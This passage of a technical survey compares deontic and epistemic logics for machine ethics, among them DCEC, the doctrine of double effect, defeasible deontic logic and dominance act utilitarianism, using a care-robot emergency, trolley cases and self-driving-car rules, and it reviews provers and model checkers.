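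The dutiful agent's rule would be a poor one for Driss, because he would drive past the accident whenever stopping would make him late for the party. The rule makes sense in the simulation because the assigned task is to save a life, so the two duties have similar stakes.

### When helping one person harms another

Sometimes the agent can help only by causing harm. Suppose the care robot is steadying the resident's husband on the stairs when she collapses. If it lets go to help her, he will fall. The doctrine of double effect, which the NATO squad's adjudicator applied, is meant for such cases. The husband's fall would be a side effect of helping her, not a means to it, because the robot could help her just as well if he kept his balance.

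In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write the doctrine in the language of DCEC. An act complies with it if:

1. The act is not forbidden.
2. Its net utility, up to some time horizon H, is greater than a positive threshold γ.
3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to perform the act.

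Their formal version leaves out the last clause. For the fourth, they need a definition of "means". Roughly, one effect is a means to a later one if the later effect would not occur if we deleted every part of the description that mentions the people or things involved in the earlier one.

They test this on two trolley problems from experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues. A runaway trolley is heading for two people on a track, at positions 4 and 5. In the first problem, the agent can divert it at position 3 onto a second track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push that person onto the first track, at position 3, so that his body stops the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

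| | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the clause about means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Does the act comply? | Yes | No |

Checking the clauses about prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both problems together. The two problems differ only on the clause about means. If we delete the third person from the first description, diverting the trolley still saves the two people, so his death is not a means of saving them. If we delete him from the second, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means.

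The printed formulas do not give these results without corrections. The clause about prohibition is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)),

where Γ is the background description, σ is the situation and ⊬ means "does not prove". An obligation not to do α is a prohibition on α, so this formula requires that Γ does *not* prove that α is free of prohibition. If Γ is consistent, any act that it proves to be forbidden passes, and any act that it proves not to be forbidden fails. The ¬ in front of O is clearly a mistake, and deleting it gives the intended clause. The definition of "means" has a similar slip. As printed, it keeps only the formulas that mention the person instead of deleting them.

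The utility clause has a deeper problem. It adds the utilities of the states that the act starts and subtracts those of the states that it ends. Diverting the trolley starts one death and ends none, because the two people on the first track are still alive, so the total is negative and the act fails the clause. The act also fails the clause about good intentions, since it starts no state with positive utility and ends none with negative utility. The program simulates each problem with and without the act. Comparing the two outcomes gives the intended net benefit of 1, since two people die without the act and one dies with it.

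### What the designers decide

Even with these corrections, the answers depend on numbers that the designers choose. If each death counts once, diverting the trolley passes a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 1. The printed formula also sums utilities over every moment until the horizon H, so a small but lasting benefit passes any threshold if H is far enough away. *Embedded Ethics*, which applies formal versions of several ethical frameworks to a drone dilemma, likewise ends by discussing the sources of subjectivity in its approach.

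The designers also supply the intentions, either directly or through the obligations from which DCEC derives them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving systems that must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only the other system's act complies with the doctrine of double effect. This seems right as a judgement of the two systems, but it is bad guidance for the one that likes killing dogs, which should still hit the dog because the alternative is to hit a human. In an emergency, it seems better to use intentions to judge the agent and to choose the act on other grounds.

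The definition of "means" also makes the doctrine forbid too much. Suppose the robot calls an ambulance, and one of the crew hurts his back lifting the resident. If we delete him from the description, nobody lifts her and she gets no treatment. His injury therefore counts as a means to her recovery, so calling the ambulance violates the doctrine. The definition tests whether the injured person was necessary to the recovery, rather than whether his injury was. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is far from perfect and offer it as a first attempt.

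Leaving out the fifth clause also allows an act to comply when it kills someone needlessly. Suppose there is also an empty third track. Diverting the trolley onto the second track still complies, because it saves one life on balance and the death there is still not a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests also requiring agents to try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. The missing clause is supposed to cover part of this condition, because its informal version ends by stating that the act is unavoidable.

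*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalised the clause later that year. The agent must want to be in a situation that offers a permissible act without bad effects, and must believe that it would not perform the harmful act if it were in one. Proving that the agent has this desire took about 0.78 seconds and proving that it has this belief took 8.378 seconds, far longer than checking the other clauses.

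However, their rule for such "if it were" statements is too permissive. It lets us prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true" whenever we can drop some of our premises so that the rest are consistent with φ and, together with φ, imply ψ. Suppose that a switch is up, a lamp is on, and the lamp is on only when the switch is up. If we keep the last premise, we can prove that the lamp would be off if the switch were down. If we keep only the premise that the lamp is on, we can prove that it would be on. Similarly, an agent that expects to perform the harmful act can prove both that it would refrain in a better situation and that it would not. To avoid this, the rule must restrict which premises we may drop.

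### Locking a gun

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, apply the doctrine to a system that controls guns. In one simulation, a man is about to shoot people at a shop, and the system locks his gun. In another, the system leaves a police officer's gun unlocked so that the officer can kill the attacker and save four other officers. Running on an Apple laptop, the group's theorem prover took less than a second to prove that the system must lock the first gun and three seconds to prove that it must not lock the second.

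The system locks the gun if it can prove that firing is forbidden and cannot prove that double effect provides an exception. The proof that firing is forbidden uses the principle that an act is forbidden if it would deprive an innocent person of the ability to pursue any of their goals. Bringsjord and colleagues define prevention as follows: one agent prevents another from achieving a goal if it knows the other's goal, knows that the other intends an act that will achieve it, knows that its own act will block the goal, and performs that act.

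A broader version of the main rule forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides the prohibition. Read literally, this version applies even to the lock, which prevents the attacker from achieving his goal. It is also circular, because shooting the attacker is forbidden unless it complies with double effect, and it complies only if it is not forbidden. Limiting the rule to innocent people avoids both problems, provided that somebody tells the system who is innocent.

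It is controversial whether double effect permits the officer's shot. Bringsjord and colleagues describe saving bystanders "by killing the criminal", which makes his death sound like a means of saving them. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) discusses a reply that goes back to Thomas Aquinas. On this view, a defender can intend only to incapacitate an attacker while foreseeing that he will die, even if the only weapon is a flame-thrower at close range. Whether the shot is permitted then depends on how finely we describe the officer's intention.

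The 2017 definition of "means" would permit the shot for a different reason. If we delete the attacker from the description, nobody is in danger, so his death is not a means to saving anyone. But the same reasoning applies to killing an innocent person who is unknowingly spreading a fatal disease. Only the clause about forbidden acts could rule out that killing.

The largest assumption is that the system can find out what a person holding a gun intends. The simulations start with this information, and knowledge in DCEC is always true, so the system cannot mistake a frightened shopkeeper for an attacker and lock the wrong gun. A real system would have only beliefs about intentions, and would need to weigh the harm of locking a defender's gun against the harm of leaving an attacker's unlocked.

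### Two casualties and one health pack

In some conflicts, the two duties are exactly alike. The RAIR Lab describes a simulated robot medic that must give a health pack to every injured soldier but has only one pack for two soldiers. Hesitation is dangerous in such cases. In a demonstration by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, a robot with very simple ethical rules had to choose which of two humans to save, and was so indecisive that it saved neither. The lab's medic uses DCEC to recognise the dilemma and then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If it finds one that satisfies its obligations well enough, it carries it out. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose.

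Whether dividing the pack helps both soldiers "well enough" depends on how much each one needs. The robot should divide it if half a pack keeps a soldier alive until help comes, but if each soldier needs a whole pack to survive, both will die if it does. The robot therefore has to know what effect half a pack has, which the duty to help every injured soldier does not specify.

DCEC's rules would only give the robot two intentions that it cannot carry out together, so forcing a choice requires an extra procedure. In Cignarale's logic, the robot would have a duty to give the whole pack to the first soldier and a duty to give it to the second. Horty's logic gives a more useful answer. If saving one soldier is as good as saving the other, and better than saving neither, the robot has a duty to give the pack to one of them but no duty to favour either, so it can toss a coin.

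## How do other deontic logics for machine ethics treat the same emergency?

Many deontic logics proposed for robots have no belief operator. Their rules refer directly to the facts or to what the robot's sensors report. This makes them simpler than DCEC or the logics of knowledge-based and doxastic duty, and raises the question of whether a robot in an emergency needs a belief operator.

### Acting only on a proof

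*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The designers translate an ethical code from ordinary language into formulas. They add general truths about time and events, and particular facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot uses all of these as premises in its proofs. It must also do whatever is obligatory, unless the available acts conflict or tie. If automated reasoning cannot settle the matter, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults people.

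Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots. R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but is expected to recover, and R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the drug to save money. The designers rank the four outcomes from best to worst: neither action is taken, only the drug is delayed, only the life support is ended, and both actions are taken. They then compare four codes, to which this report gives descriptive names.

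| Code | What it requires | Outcomes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | R1 ends the life support | Third or worst |
| Very harsh | R1 ends the life support and R2 delays the drug | Worst |
| Humane | R2 gives the drug on time | Best or third |
| Fully humane | R2 gives the drug on time and R1 continues the life support | Best |

Only the fully humane code implies the best outcome, so the designers should install it. The proof uses an axiomatised version of Horty's stit logic and also assumes that the robots meet their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the agent ought to see to it that it has that obligation. In Horty's logic every obligation is stringent, because what an agent ought to do at a moment is settled at that moment, and the agent trivially ought to see to anything settled. The proof therefore assumes that the robots always do their duty, and it shows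 that the fully humane code leads to the best outcome if they obey it. This is useful for choosing a code, but it doesn't test the main proposal, which is about a robot checking its own acts one at a time.

For the care robot, the code could contain two rules: if the resident has collapsed, the robot ought to call an ambulance, and if she has neither collapsed nor consented, it ought not to call. If *e* ("she has collapsed") is among its premises, the robot can prove that it ought to call and, by axiom D, that it may. But after the thud, it can prove neither *e* nor ¬*e*, so it cannot prove that calling is permitted or that *not* calling is permitted.

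Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot stop and ask. This is sensible when the doubtful act is ending someone's life support, because the patient stays alive while people decide. But when the resident may be dying on the floor, suspending the robot's behaviour has the same effect as deciding not to call for help. To use this method in emergencies, designers would need to specify what the robot does while it waits for an answer.

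They also admit that the method does not yet cover situations in which somebody has already breached a duty, which is how an emergency can begin. Their example is a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which a surgeon fails to perform a lifesaving operation.

The designers' ranking of the outcomes matters as much as the code. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues rework the hospital case with two rankings. The utilitarian ranking scores each outcome by its average utility for the two robots: 1.5 if R1 ends the life support and R2 delays the drug, 1 if only the drug is delayed, 0.5 if only the life support is ended, and 0 if neither happens. The deontological ranking places outcomes with less harm higher, so doing neither comes first, doing both comes last, and the other two outcomes are tied. R1 should therefore end the life support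 and R2 should delay the drug under the utilitarian ranking, but neither robot should do so under the deontological one.

Baniasadi and colleagues propose to treat one ranking as the main one and use the other only to break ties. If the deontological ranking is the main one, using the utilities to break its tie places a delayed drug above a terminated patient, which gives the same order as in the 2006 paper. However, their formal definition counts one outcome as at least as good as another if *either* ranking does. Since the two rankings disagree about every pair except the one the deontological ranking treats as equal, all four outcomes tie, and neither robot has a duty to do anything in particular.

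Even with the intended order, their comparison of acts is too strict. One act is better than another only if each of its outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other. Giving the drug on time might coincide with R1 ending the life support, which is worse than a delay without a killing, so under this comparison R2 has no duty to give the drug. The comparison needs Horty's "states", which hold fixed what the other agent does. Giving the drug on time is then better than delaying it whatever R1 does, so R2 has a duty to give it.

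### Rules for cars

Under Horty's theory, also called dominance act utilitarianism, an agent objectively ought to bring about whatever all its undominated acts guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas combine this theory with a standard temporal logic and apply it to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars. If every car followed these rules, there would supposedly be no accidents.

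One rule forbids hitting another car from behind. Its obvious translation is O_α ¬*hit*: car α ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind. The difficulty is that a collision may become unavoidable through no fault of the car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas see little value in a duty that remains in force when no controller could meet it, so they replace the rule with

O_α ¬[α dstit: *hit*].

Here "dstit" means "deliberately sees to it that". An agent deliberately sees to it that φ if its act guarantees φ and φ was not already settled. The follow-up paper *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains this as the idea that an agent truly does something only if it could have chosen not to. If a collision is already certain, no car can deliberately see to it that the collision happens, so every car satisfies the new rule.

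But the new rule is also weaker when a collision is still avoidable. A car that drives much too close and has a 99% chance of hitting the car in front complies, because it has not guaranteed a collision. The original rule would have required it to choose an act that excludes a collision, if one was available. Similarly, a rule that the care robot must not deliberately see to the resident's death would let it go on vacuuming after the thud, since a neighbour might still come in and help.

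Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the same operator to criticise RSS, which makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. Suppose a car can cause an accident between two *other* cars, for example by cutting suddenly across two lanes. On their reading, RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining from this. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows the car to cause the accident.

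This is a fair objection to the rules, although the formula covers less than it is meant to, which includes cars that "facilitate" an accident. A sudden lane change usually makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it, because other drivers may react in time. In that case, the car has not deliberately seen to it that an accident happens.

RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, which comes close to a general emergency duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave this rule out because it is too vague to formalise. To make it precise, someone would have to decide how sure the car must be that an accident is about to happen, and how sure that swerving will not cause a second one. A logic without beliefs or probabilities cannot express either requirement.

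The care robot shows the same gap, because whether it objectively ought to call depends on whether the resident has collapsed, which it cannot observe. Making the duty conditional on the thud, which the robot can detect, does not close the gap. This logic evaluates a conditional duty by comparing the acts only on histories in which the condition is true. The thud has occurred in every history that is still possible, whether or not the resident has collapsed, so the condition excludes none of them.

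### Rules with exceptions and fallbacks

Defeasible deontic logic derives duties from rules that the designers write, instead of from the values of outcomes. A condition that the robot can detect therefore makes a real difference. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, define a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a relation that gives some rules priority over others. The notation is as follows:

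- *a* → *c* is a strict rule. Whenever *a* holds, *c* follows.
- *a* ⇒ *c* is a defeasible rule. If *a* holds, *c* follows unless a conflicting rule with higher priority also applies.
- *a* ⇒_O *c* makes *c* obligatory, and *a* ⇒_P *c* makes it permitted.
- *b*₁ ⊗ *b*₂ is a chain of duties. The agent ought to bring about *b*₁, but if the facts show that *b*₁ is false, it ought to bring about *b*₂.

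Three rules are enough for the care robot:

1. no_consent ⇒_O ¬call
2. thud ⇒_O call ⊗ sound_siren
3. shout ⇒_O ¬call

Rule 2 has priority over rule 1, and rule 3 over rule 2. When the robot hears the thud, it ought to call, and this obligation overrides the resident's instruction. If the phone line is dead, it ought to sound its siren. If the resident then shouts that she is fine, it ought not to call. The theory produces no contradiction at any point, and the robot never concludes that the house is on fire.

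The chain handles a case that caused trouble for DCEC, in which the robot intends to call but the call fails. The siren becomes a duty only when the facts show that no call has been made, but this is also true at 10:00, when the robot has only just heard the thud. Because the logic has no clock, the designers need to add a separate fact, such as "the deadline has passed", to distinguish a failed call from one that has not happened yet.

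Waldner and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. The arm had to move the cube to the opposite side, but the direct route ran through the centre cell, which was off limits. Their laws included:

- cube ⇒_O ¬in_cell(4): the cube ought not to be in the centre.
- sign(green) ⇒_P in_cell(4): a green sign permits it to be there. This law has priority over the ban.
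- cube ⇒_O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4): if the cube is in the centre anyway, the arm ought to move it out.

The sign turned green only if the arm first pushed the cube to a yellow cell without crossing the centre. If it had already crossed the centre, the sign turned red. One law then required the cube to be in the centre while another still forbade it, and a further law made the arm stop moving. Stopping is safe for an arm with a cube, but it is a poor response for a robot whose duties conflict in an emergency, as with the hospital robots.

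Each design ran on 400 tasks. The "social" arm discarded every planned move it predicted would break a law. It kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored the laws. The exception also worked. When the sign was green, the social arm pushed the cube into the centre on 53.5% of the decisions where it could, compared with 7.4% when the ban applied.

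Another experiment added a law mid-run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell and switched the sign back to white, which cancelled any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there with permission. The fallback duty got it out by the next step in 114 of the 152.

The main weakness was perception. The arm's only inputs were a camera image and its own joint positions, and it used a learned model to predict where the cube would end up. An otherwise identical arm that received the cube's true position obeyed the laws in 93% of runs. The social arm reached 88.7% when it treated the cube as slightly larger than it was, which left a margin for error.

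Perception errors also triggered duties that had no basis in fact. The duty to move the cube out of the centre came into force 129 times for the social arm, but in 68 of these cases (53%) the cube was not in the centre. These are false alarms like the care robot's, in which the rule is right and the reasoning is valid but one of the premises is false.

The results also depend on what "in the centre" means. The social arm complied in 65.5% of runs when any overlap with the centre along the cube's path counted as a violation of the ban, and in 97.8% of the same runs when only the resting position of the cube's middle point counted. Designers of a care robot face the same choice over words such as "collapsed", which may or may not cover a resident who has slid slowly from her chair to the floor.

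### Agents with beliefs, intentions and obligations

Defeasible deontic logic can also include operators for belief, intention and obligation. Waldner and colleagues take these from *BIO Logical Agents* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2007). The operators define types of agent by which of the three prevails in a conflict. As Waldner and colleagues describe them, beliefs come first for a realistic agent, obligations for a social agent and intentions for a deviant agent.

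Governatori and Rotolo describe the social agent more narrowly, as one whose obligations prevail over its intentions. This definition seems better. A robot should drop its plan to vacuum when it ought to call an ambulance, but it should not believe that the resident is safe just because it has a duty to keep her safe.

The experiment does not test these operators. None of the laws contains one, and the types only determine how the planner handles moves that break a law. The "realistic" arm ignores violations, the social arm discards illegal moves, and the "deviant" arm adds a penalty equal to half a cell of progress for each violation, so it breaks a law only when this brings the cube enough closer to the goal.

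The laws do, however, distinguish belief from fact in another way, by using two expressions for the cube's position. in_cell(4) means that the arm's model *predicts* the cube is in the centre, and occupies(4) means that it is really there. The first is in effect a belief, although the logic treats it as an ordinary fact.

### Can a sensor reading stand in for a belief?

A robot can apply a rule only to the information it has. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines a defeasible norm as active when its condition follows from the knowledge base. If the condition is "she has collapsed", the robot acts when its stored information implies that she has collapsed, even if that information is wrong. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also avoids belief operators. It represents an ideal reasoner's beliefs as premises and applies default rules to them. On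 this view, a belief operator would be redundant because the robot already believes everything in its premises.

Designers can make the rule clearer still by putting the sensor reading in it, as in "if the fall sensor reports a fall, call an ambulance". The robot can always tell whether this condition holds. Like a belief-based rule, it gives the robot the same duty in a real emergency and a false alarm. Designers can combine readings, for example by requiring a thud and then no answer to a question. They can also check a log afterwards to see which reading led to which act. Waldner and colleagues found the 68 false alarms by comparing such a log with the true positions in the simulation.

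Such a rule can even represent some mistakes. "The sensor reports a fall and she has not fallen" is an ordinary conjunction of two facts, but it describes the sensor's mistake rather than the robot's. If the robot knows the sensor's battery is flat, it may receive the report and not believe it. It may also come to believe that she has fallen without any report, because she has not got up for breakfast or answered the door. To represent the robot's mistake, the designers need a single expression for "the robot takes her to have fallen", however it reached that conclusion.

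These logics could add the robot's belief as one more atom, as Waldner and colleagues did with in_cell(4). But an atom has no internal structure, so somebody would have to write a specific rule to connect "the robot believes she has fallen" with "the robot believes she needs help". A belief operator comes with general rules that apply to every statement inside it.

The difference matters more when other people's beliefs affect what the robot ought to do. Suppose the robot's call to the ambulance service fails, but the resident's son heard it dialling and believes the call got through, so he does not make one himself. The robot ought to tell him that the call failed. This duty depends on his false belief, which no sensor detects. If *g* stands for "the call got through", *r* for the robot and *s* for the son, the condition is B_r ¬*g* ∧ B_r B_s *g*, which means the robot believes that the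 call failed and that the son believes it succeeded.

Here too, a designer could write a special rule, such as "if the son heard dialling but not the error message, tell him". This becomes impractical as the number of cases grows. With three agents and ten facts, there are 30 possible beliefs that a fact holds and another 60 that a different agent believes a fact holds, not counting beliefs that something is false.

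*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) offers a compromise that combines full belief operators with very simple duties. An agent's duties apply only to single acts. O(*x*|φ) means *x* is obligatory under condition φ, F(*x*|φ) means it is forbidden, and φ can contain beliefs. When φ holds, the unconditional duty follows. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the act whose violations have the lowest total weight.

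The logic also distinguishes what an agent believes from what it merely cannot rule out. In one example, a self-driving car believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and it ought to move to the right, but it does not know whether there is a cyclist there. Failing to make way has weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. The car assumes the worst about anything it is unsure of, so it assigns weight 2 to moving right and weight 1 to staying put, and it stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have had weight 0.

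Engesser and Ciabattoni remove this mismatch by rewriting the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car ought to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Staying put now breaches neither norm, whether one judges by the facts or by the car's beliefs. They prove that the two ways of judging agree if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true.

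The proof needs only part of the second condition. An agent's beliefs about the emergency can be false without affecting the result, because the norms depend on whether it has those beliefs, and it always knows whether it does. Its beliefs need to be true only about which norms exist and about anything the norms require that its own choice does not settle. The result therefore covers the care robot's false alarm. Under a norm to call if it believes that she has collapsed, the robot that heard a box drop and believed she had collapsed does its duty by calling, on either way of judging.

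The drawback of this agreement is that no norm is violated, even though the ambulance is still waiting behind a car that could safely have moved over. Under the original, fact-based norms, the car violates its duty to make way, and a designer who sees many such violations has a reason to fit a better camera. It seems better to let the robot choose by the belief-based norms and to keep the fact-based ones for judging the results.

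The logic also doesn't let a designer make the robot call when the probability that she has collapsed is, say, 20%. O(*c*|B_r *e*) makes the robot call only when it believes that she has collapsed, and replacing belief with "cannot rule out" makes it call after almost every thud, with no option in between. A norm also cannot require an agent to have a particular belief, so the logic cannot state a duty to find out whether she has collapsed.

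The case for the operator is also weaker in practice than in theory. To make the decision, Engesser and Ciabattoni use a finite list of beliefs, each about a single fact or norm, and somebody has to specify in advance which of them hold. This is close to giving each belief its own atom. The operator still excludes impossible combinations, such as believing both that she has collapsed and that she has not. It also ensures that an agent that believes in a norm and believes its condition holds will believe in the resulting duty.

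Sensor conditions and priorities seem sufficient for deciding what a robot should do if it works alone and has a short list of alarms, and they are easier to inspect than a belief operator. The operator is worth the extra complexity when the robot has to account for people's false beliefs, or when somebody has to judge the robot's own mistakes.

### The systems compared

The table shows how these logics and the main earlier ones treat the care robot example. The false-alarm column covers the dropped box, and the last column covers the conflict between calling and obeying the resident's instruction.

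| System | Belief | Time | False alarm | Uncertainty | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCEC | Operator | Times on beliefs and duties | Intention to call | Not represented | Two incompatible intentions |
| DCEC with graded beliefs | Operator with strengths | Times on beliefs and duties | Belief in a collapse until stronger evidence defeats it | Levels of strength | Levels rank beliefs, not duties |
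| Knowledge-based obligation | Knowledge operator | Shared clock | No duty either way | Duty only if the act is good in every possible case | Values decide |
| Default obligation | Justified belief | Shared clock | Duty to call until the robot learns more | Only the most plausible cases count | Values decide |
| Doxastic ought | Probabilities | Branching time | Duty to call | Expected value | Values decide |
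| DeoTEL | An atom | Successive moments, with deadlines | Duty to call until a rule cancels it | Defaults without degrees | Exceptions |
| Grossi and colleagues | Knowledge operator | Sequence of events | Duty not to call | Best case the robot cannot rule out | Ranking decides |
| Cignarale | Situations the agent considers possible | Sequence of acts | Depends on how the designer divides the possibilities | Average over equally weighted possibilities | Values decide |
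| Provable permission | None | Background axioms | Call, if the premises include a collapse | Stop and consult people | The code must settle it |
| Dominance act utilitarianism | None | Branching time | Duty not to call | Covers the future, not hidden facts | Values decide |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Optional operator, absent from the robot laws | Atoms only | Duty to call | Defaults without degrees | Priorities between rules |
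| Engesser and Ciabattoni | Operator | None | Duty to call under a belief-based norm | Worst case the robot cannot rule out | Weights |

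## Can a machine run these logics, and what has been tested?

The care robot has two minutes to call an ambulance, so it matters how long a program takes to work out what the robot ought to do. Programs can do this in two ways. A theorem prover searches for a proof that a duty follows from the premises. A model checker starts with a complete description of one system and its possible futures, and tests whether the duty holds in that system.

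Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Given enough time, a good prover will find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. DCEC contains first-order logic, so it has the same limit. If the robot's prover is still running at 10:02, the robot cannot tell whether the prover is about to find a proof or no proof exists.

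In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that undecidability will eventually cause trouble, but point out that people who verify software routinely cope with the same limit. Bringsjord and colleagues go further and require a reasoner to be able to tackle particular cases of undecidable problems. This is a fair reply, because the lack of a method that works for every formula implies little about any one formula, and the group's trolley and gun proofs took seconds at most.

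Some clauses of the doctrine of double effect require that a certain claim, such as that the act is forbidden, cannot be proved from the background description. No program can confirm in every case that a proof does not exist. In practice, it has to stop searching after a time limit and treat the failure to find a proof as permission, so a program with a short limit may permit acts that it would forbid with a longer one.

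Designers can choose which error a robot makes when it runs out of time to finish a proof. If it calls only when it can prove that calling is permitted, it makes no call. If it calls unless it can prove that calling is forbidden, at worst it makes an unnecessary call. Acting by default seems better for calling an ambulance, and requiring proof of permission seems better for using a weapon.

### What logicians have proved

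A logic is sound if everything it proves is true in all its models, and complete if it proves everything that is true in all of them. It is decidable if a program can correctly determine, for any formula, whether it is provable.

| Logic | Soundness and completeness | Decidability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Both proved | Decidable |
| DCEC | Soundness of one rule in a small fragment | Undecidable |
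| Knowledge-based obligation | Complete axioms left for later work | Left open |
| Objective, subjective and doxastic oughts | Both proved | Decidable |
| Dominance act utilitarianism | Proof system for a simplified version | Programs can check finite models |
| Defeasible logic without variables | Defined by its proof rules | Decidable, and fast |

The entry for the three oughts refers to the 2021 stit logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen. The entry for defeasible logic refers to Michael Maher's 2001 proof that the time needed to draw all of a theory's conclusions grows only in proportion to the theory's length.

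Decidability is less important to the robot than it may seem, because the robot does not need to work out which formulas of the doxastic logic hold in every possible model. It has one model, with its own probabilities and values, and only has to compare the expected value of calling with that of not calling, which takes almost no time. The hard part is obtaining the probabilities and values.

### How ShadowProver works

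DCEC's main prover is ShadowProver. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe how it works on a cut-down calculus with operators only for beliefs, obligations and goals:

1. Replace each modal formula, such as "the robot believes that she has collapsed", with a plain atom, called its shadow.
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
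3. Otherwise, go back to the original premises, apply the modal rules, reason forward from what each agent believes, and add the results to the premises.
4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. If it does, return to the first step.

For example, the robot believes that there was a thud, that a thud means a collapse, and that it ought to call if she has collapsed. The prover has to show that calling is one of the robot's goals. In the first round, the three beliefs become the atoms *p*, *q* and *s*, and the conclusion becomes *g*. Nothing connects *g* with the other three, so the first-order prover fails. ShadowProver then reasons from the contents of the beliefs and adds "the robot believes that she has collapsed". It can now apply the modal rule that an agent has an act as a goal if it believes a condition holds and believes that it has a duty to perform the act under that condition.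 ShadowProver adds the conclusion that calling is a goal, whose shadow is *g*, and the first-order prover succeeds at once.

The earlier contradiction about the investigator arose from replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" inside a statement about what she knows. Shadowing avoids this by turning the two statements about her knowledge into unrelated atoms, which contain no names to replace.

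If we take the published description literally, the method is unsound. For example, the premises "there is someone who the robot believes has fallen" and "the robot calls an ambulance for everyone who it believes has fallen" both contain the formula "the robot believes that *x* has fallen". The method replaces this formula with a single atom *p*, which drops the *x*. The first premise becomes *p*, and the second becomes "for everyone, if *p*, the robot calls an ambulance for them". Together they imply that the robot calls an ambulance for every person in the building. Keeping *x* as part of the atom would prevent this. The program may do so, although RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page also describes the shadows as plain propositional variables. A proof of soundness would have to deal with such cases, but Govindarajulu and colleagues left proofs of soundness and completeness for later.

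The cut-down calculus also drops the third premise of R14, that the obligation really exists, so a robot tricked into believing it ought to unlock the front door adopts that goal.

In full DCEC, the loop may also never report failure, because there is always something new to derive. One rule takes common knowledge of a fact and derives that the robot knows it, that the resident's son knows that the robot knows it, and so on.

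ShadowProver is hard to compare with other provers because Govindarajulu and colleagues know of no similar system for DCEC. More standard logics can instead be translated into higher-order logic, which already has strong provers. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) describes the results of such translations as convincing, and other researchers have used the same approach to encode a logic of conditional obligation in the proof assistant Isabelle.

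### Checking a car's obligations

A model checker always finishes if the model is finite. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present the first model-checking algorithm for dominance act utilitarianism. They describe a car as an automaton, which has a finite set of states and a set of weighted moves between them. The weights determine the value of each future. For example, a move's weight could be the time left before a collision, and a future's value could be the smallest such time along it. To test whether the car ought to see to it that φ, the program takes three steps:

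1. For each action the car can take now, it finds the best and worst values of the futures that begin with that action.
2. It discards any action whose best future is worse than the worst future of some other action.
3. It uses a standard model checker to test whether each remaining action guarantees φ. If all of them do, the car has the obligation.

The running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of φ. For a conditional obligation, it also grows exponentially with how far into the future the condition extends.

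The second step is less sensitive than Horty's definition, which compares two actions while holding fixed what everyone else does. Under that definition, the first gambler in the earlier example ought to choose heads. Heads yields between 5 and 10 and tails between 4 and 9, so a program that compares only these overlapping ranges keeps both actions and finds no duty.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller that merges a car onto a highway and takes it off again. They found that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, except in the state where it has already abandoned the merge. It has no duty even to avoid a collision at the next moment. This is because another driver can always hit it, and in this logic an agent ought to bring about only what it can guarantee. In real traffic, a car would therefore almost never have a duty not to crash.

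In a second version of the automaton, the other driver causes a collision only by driving aggressively at one point where the car does not yield. If yielding has a high enough weight, the car ought to avoid a collision at the next moment. With other weights, it no longer has this duty and is permitted to drive aggressively.

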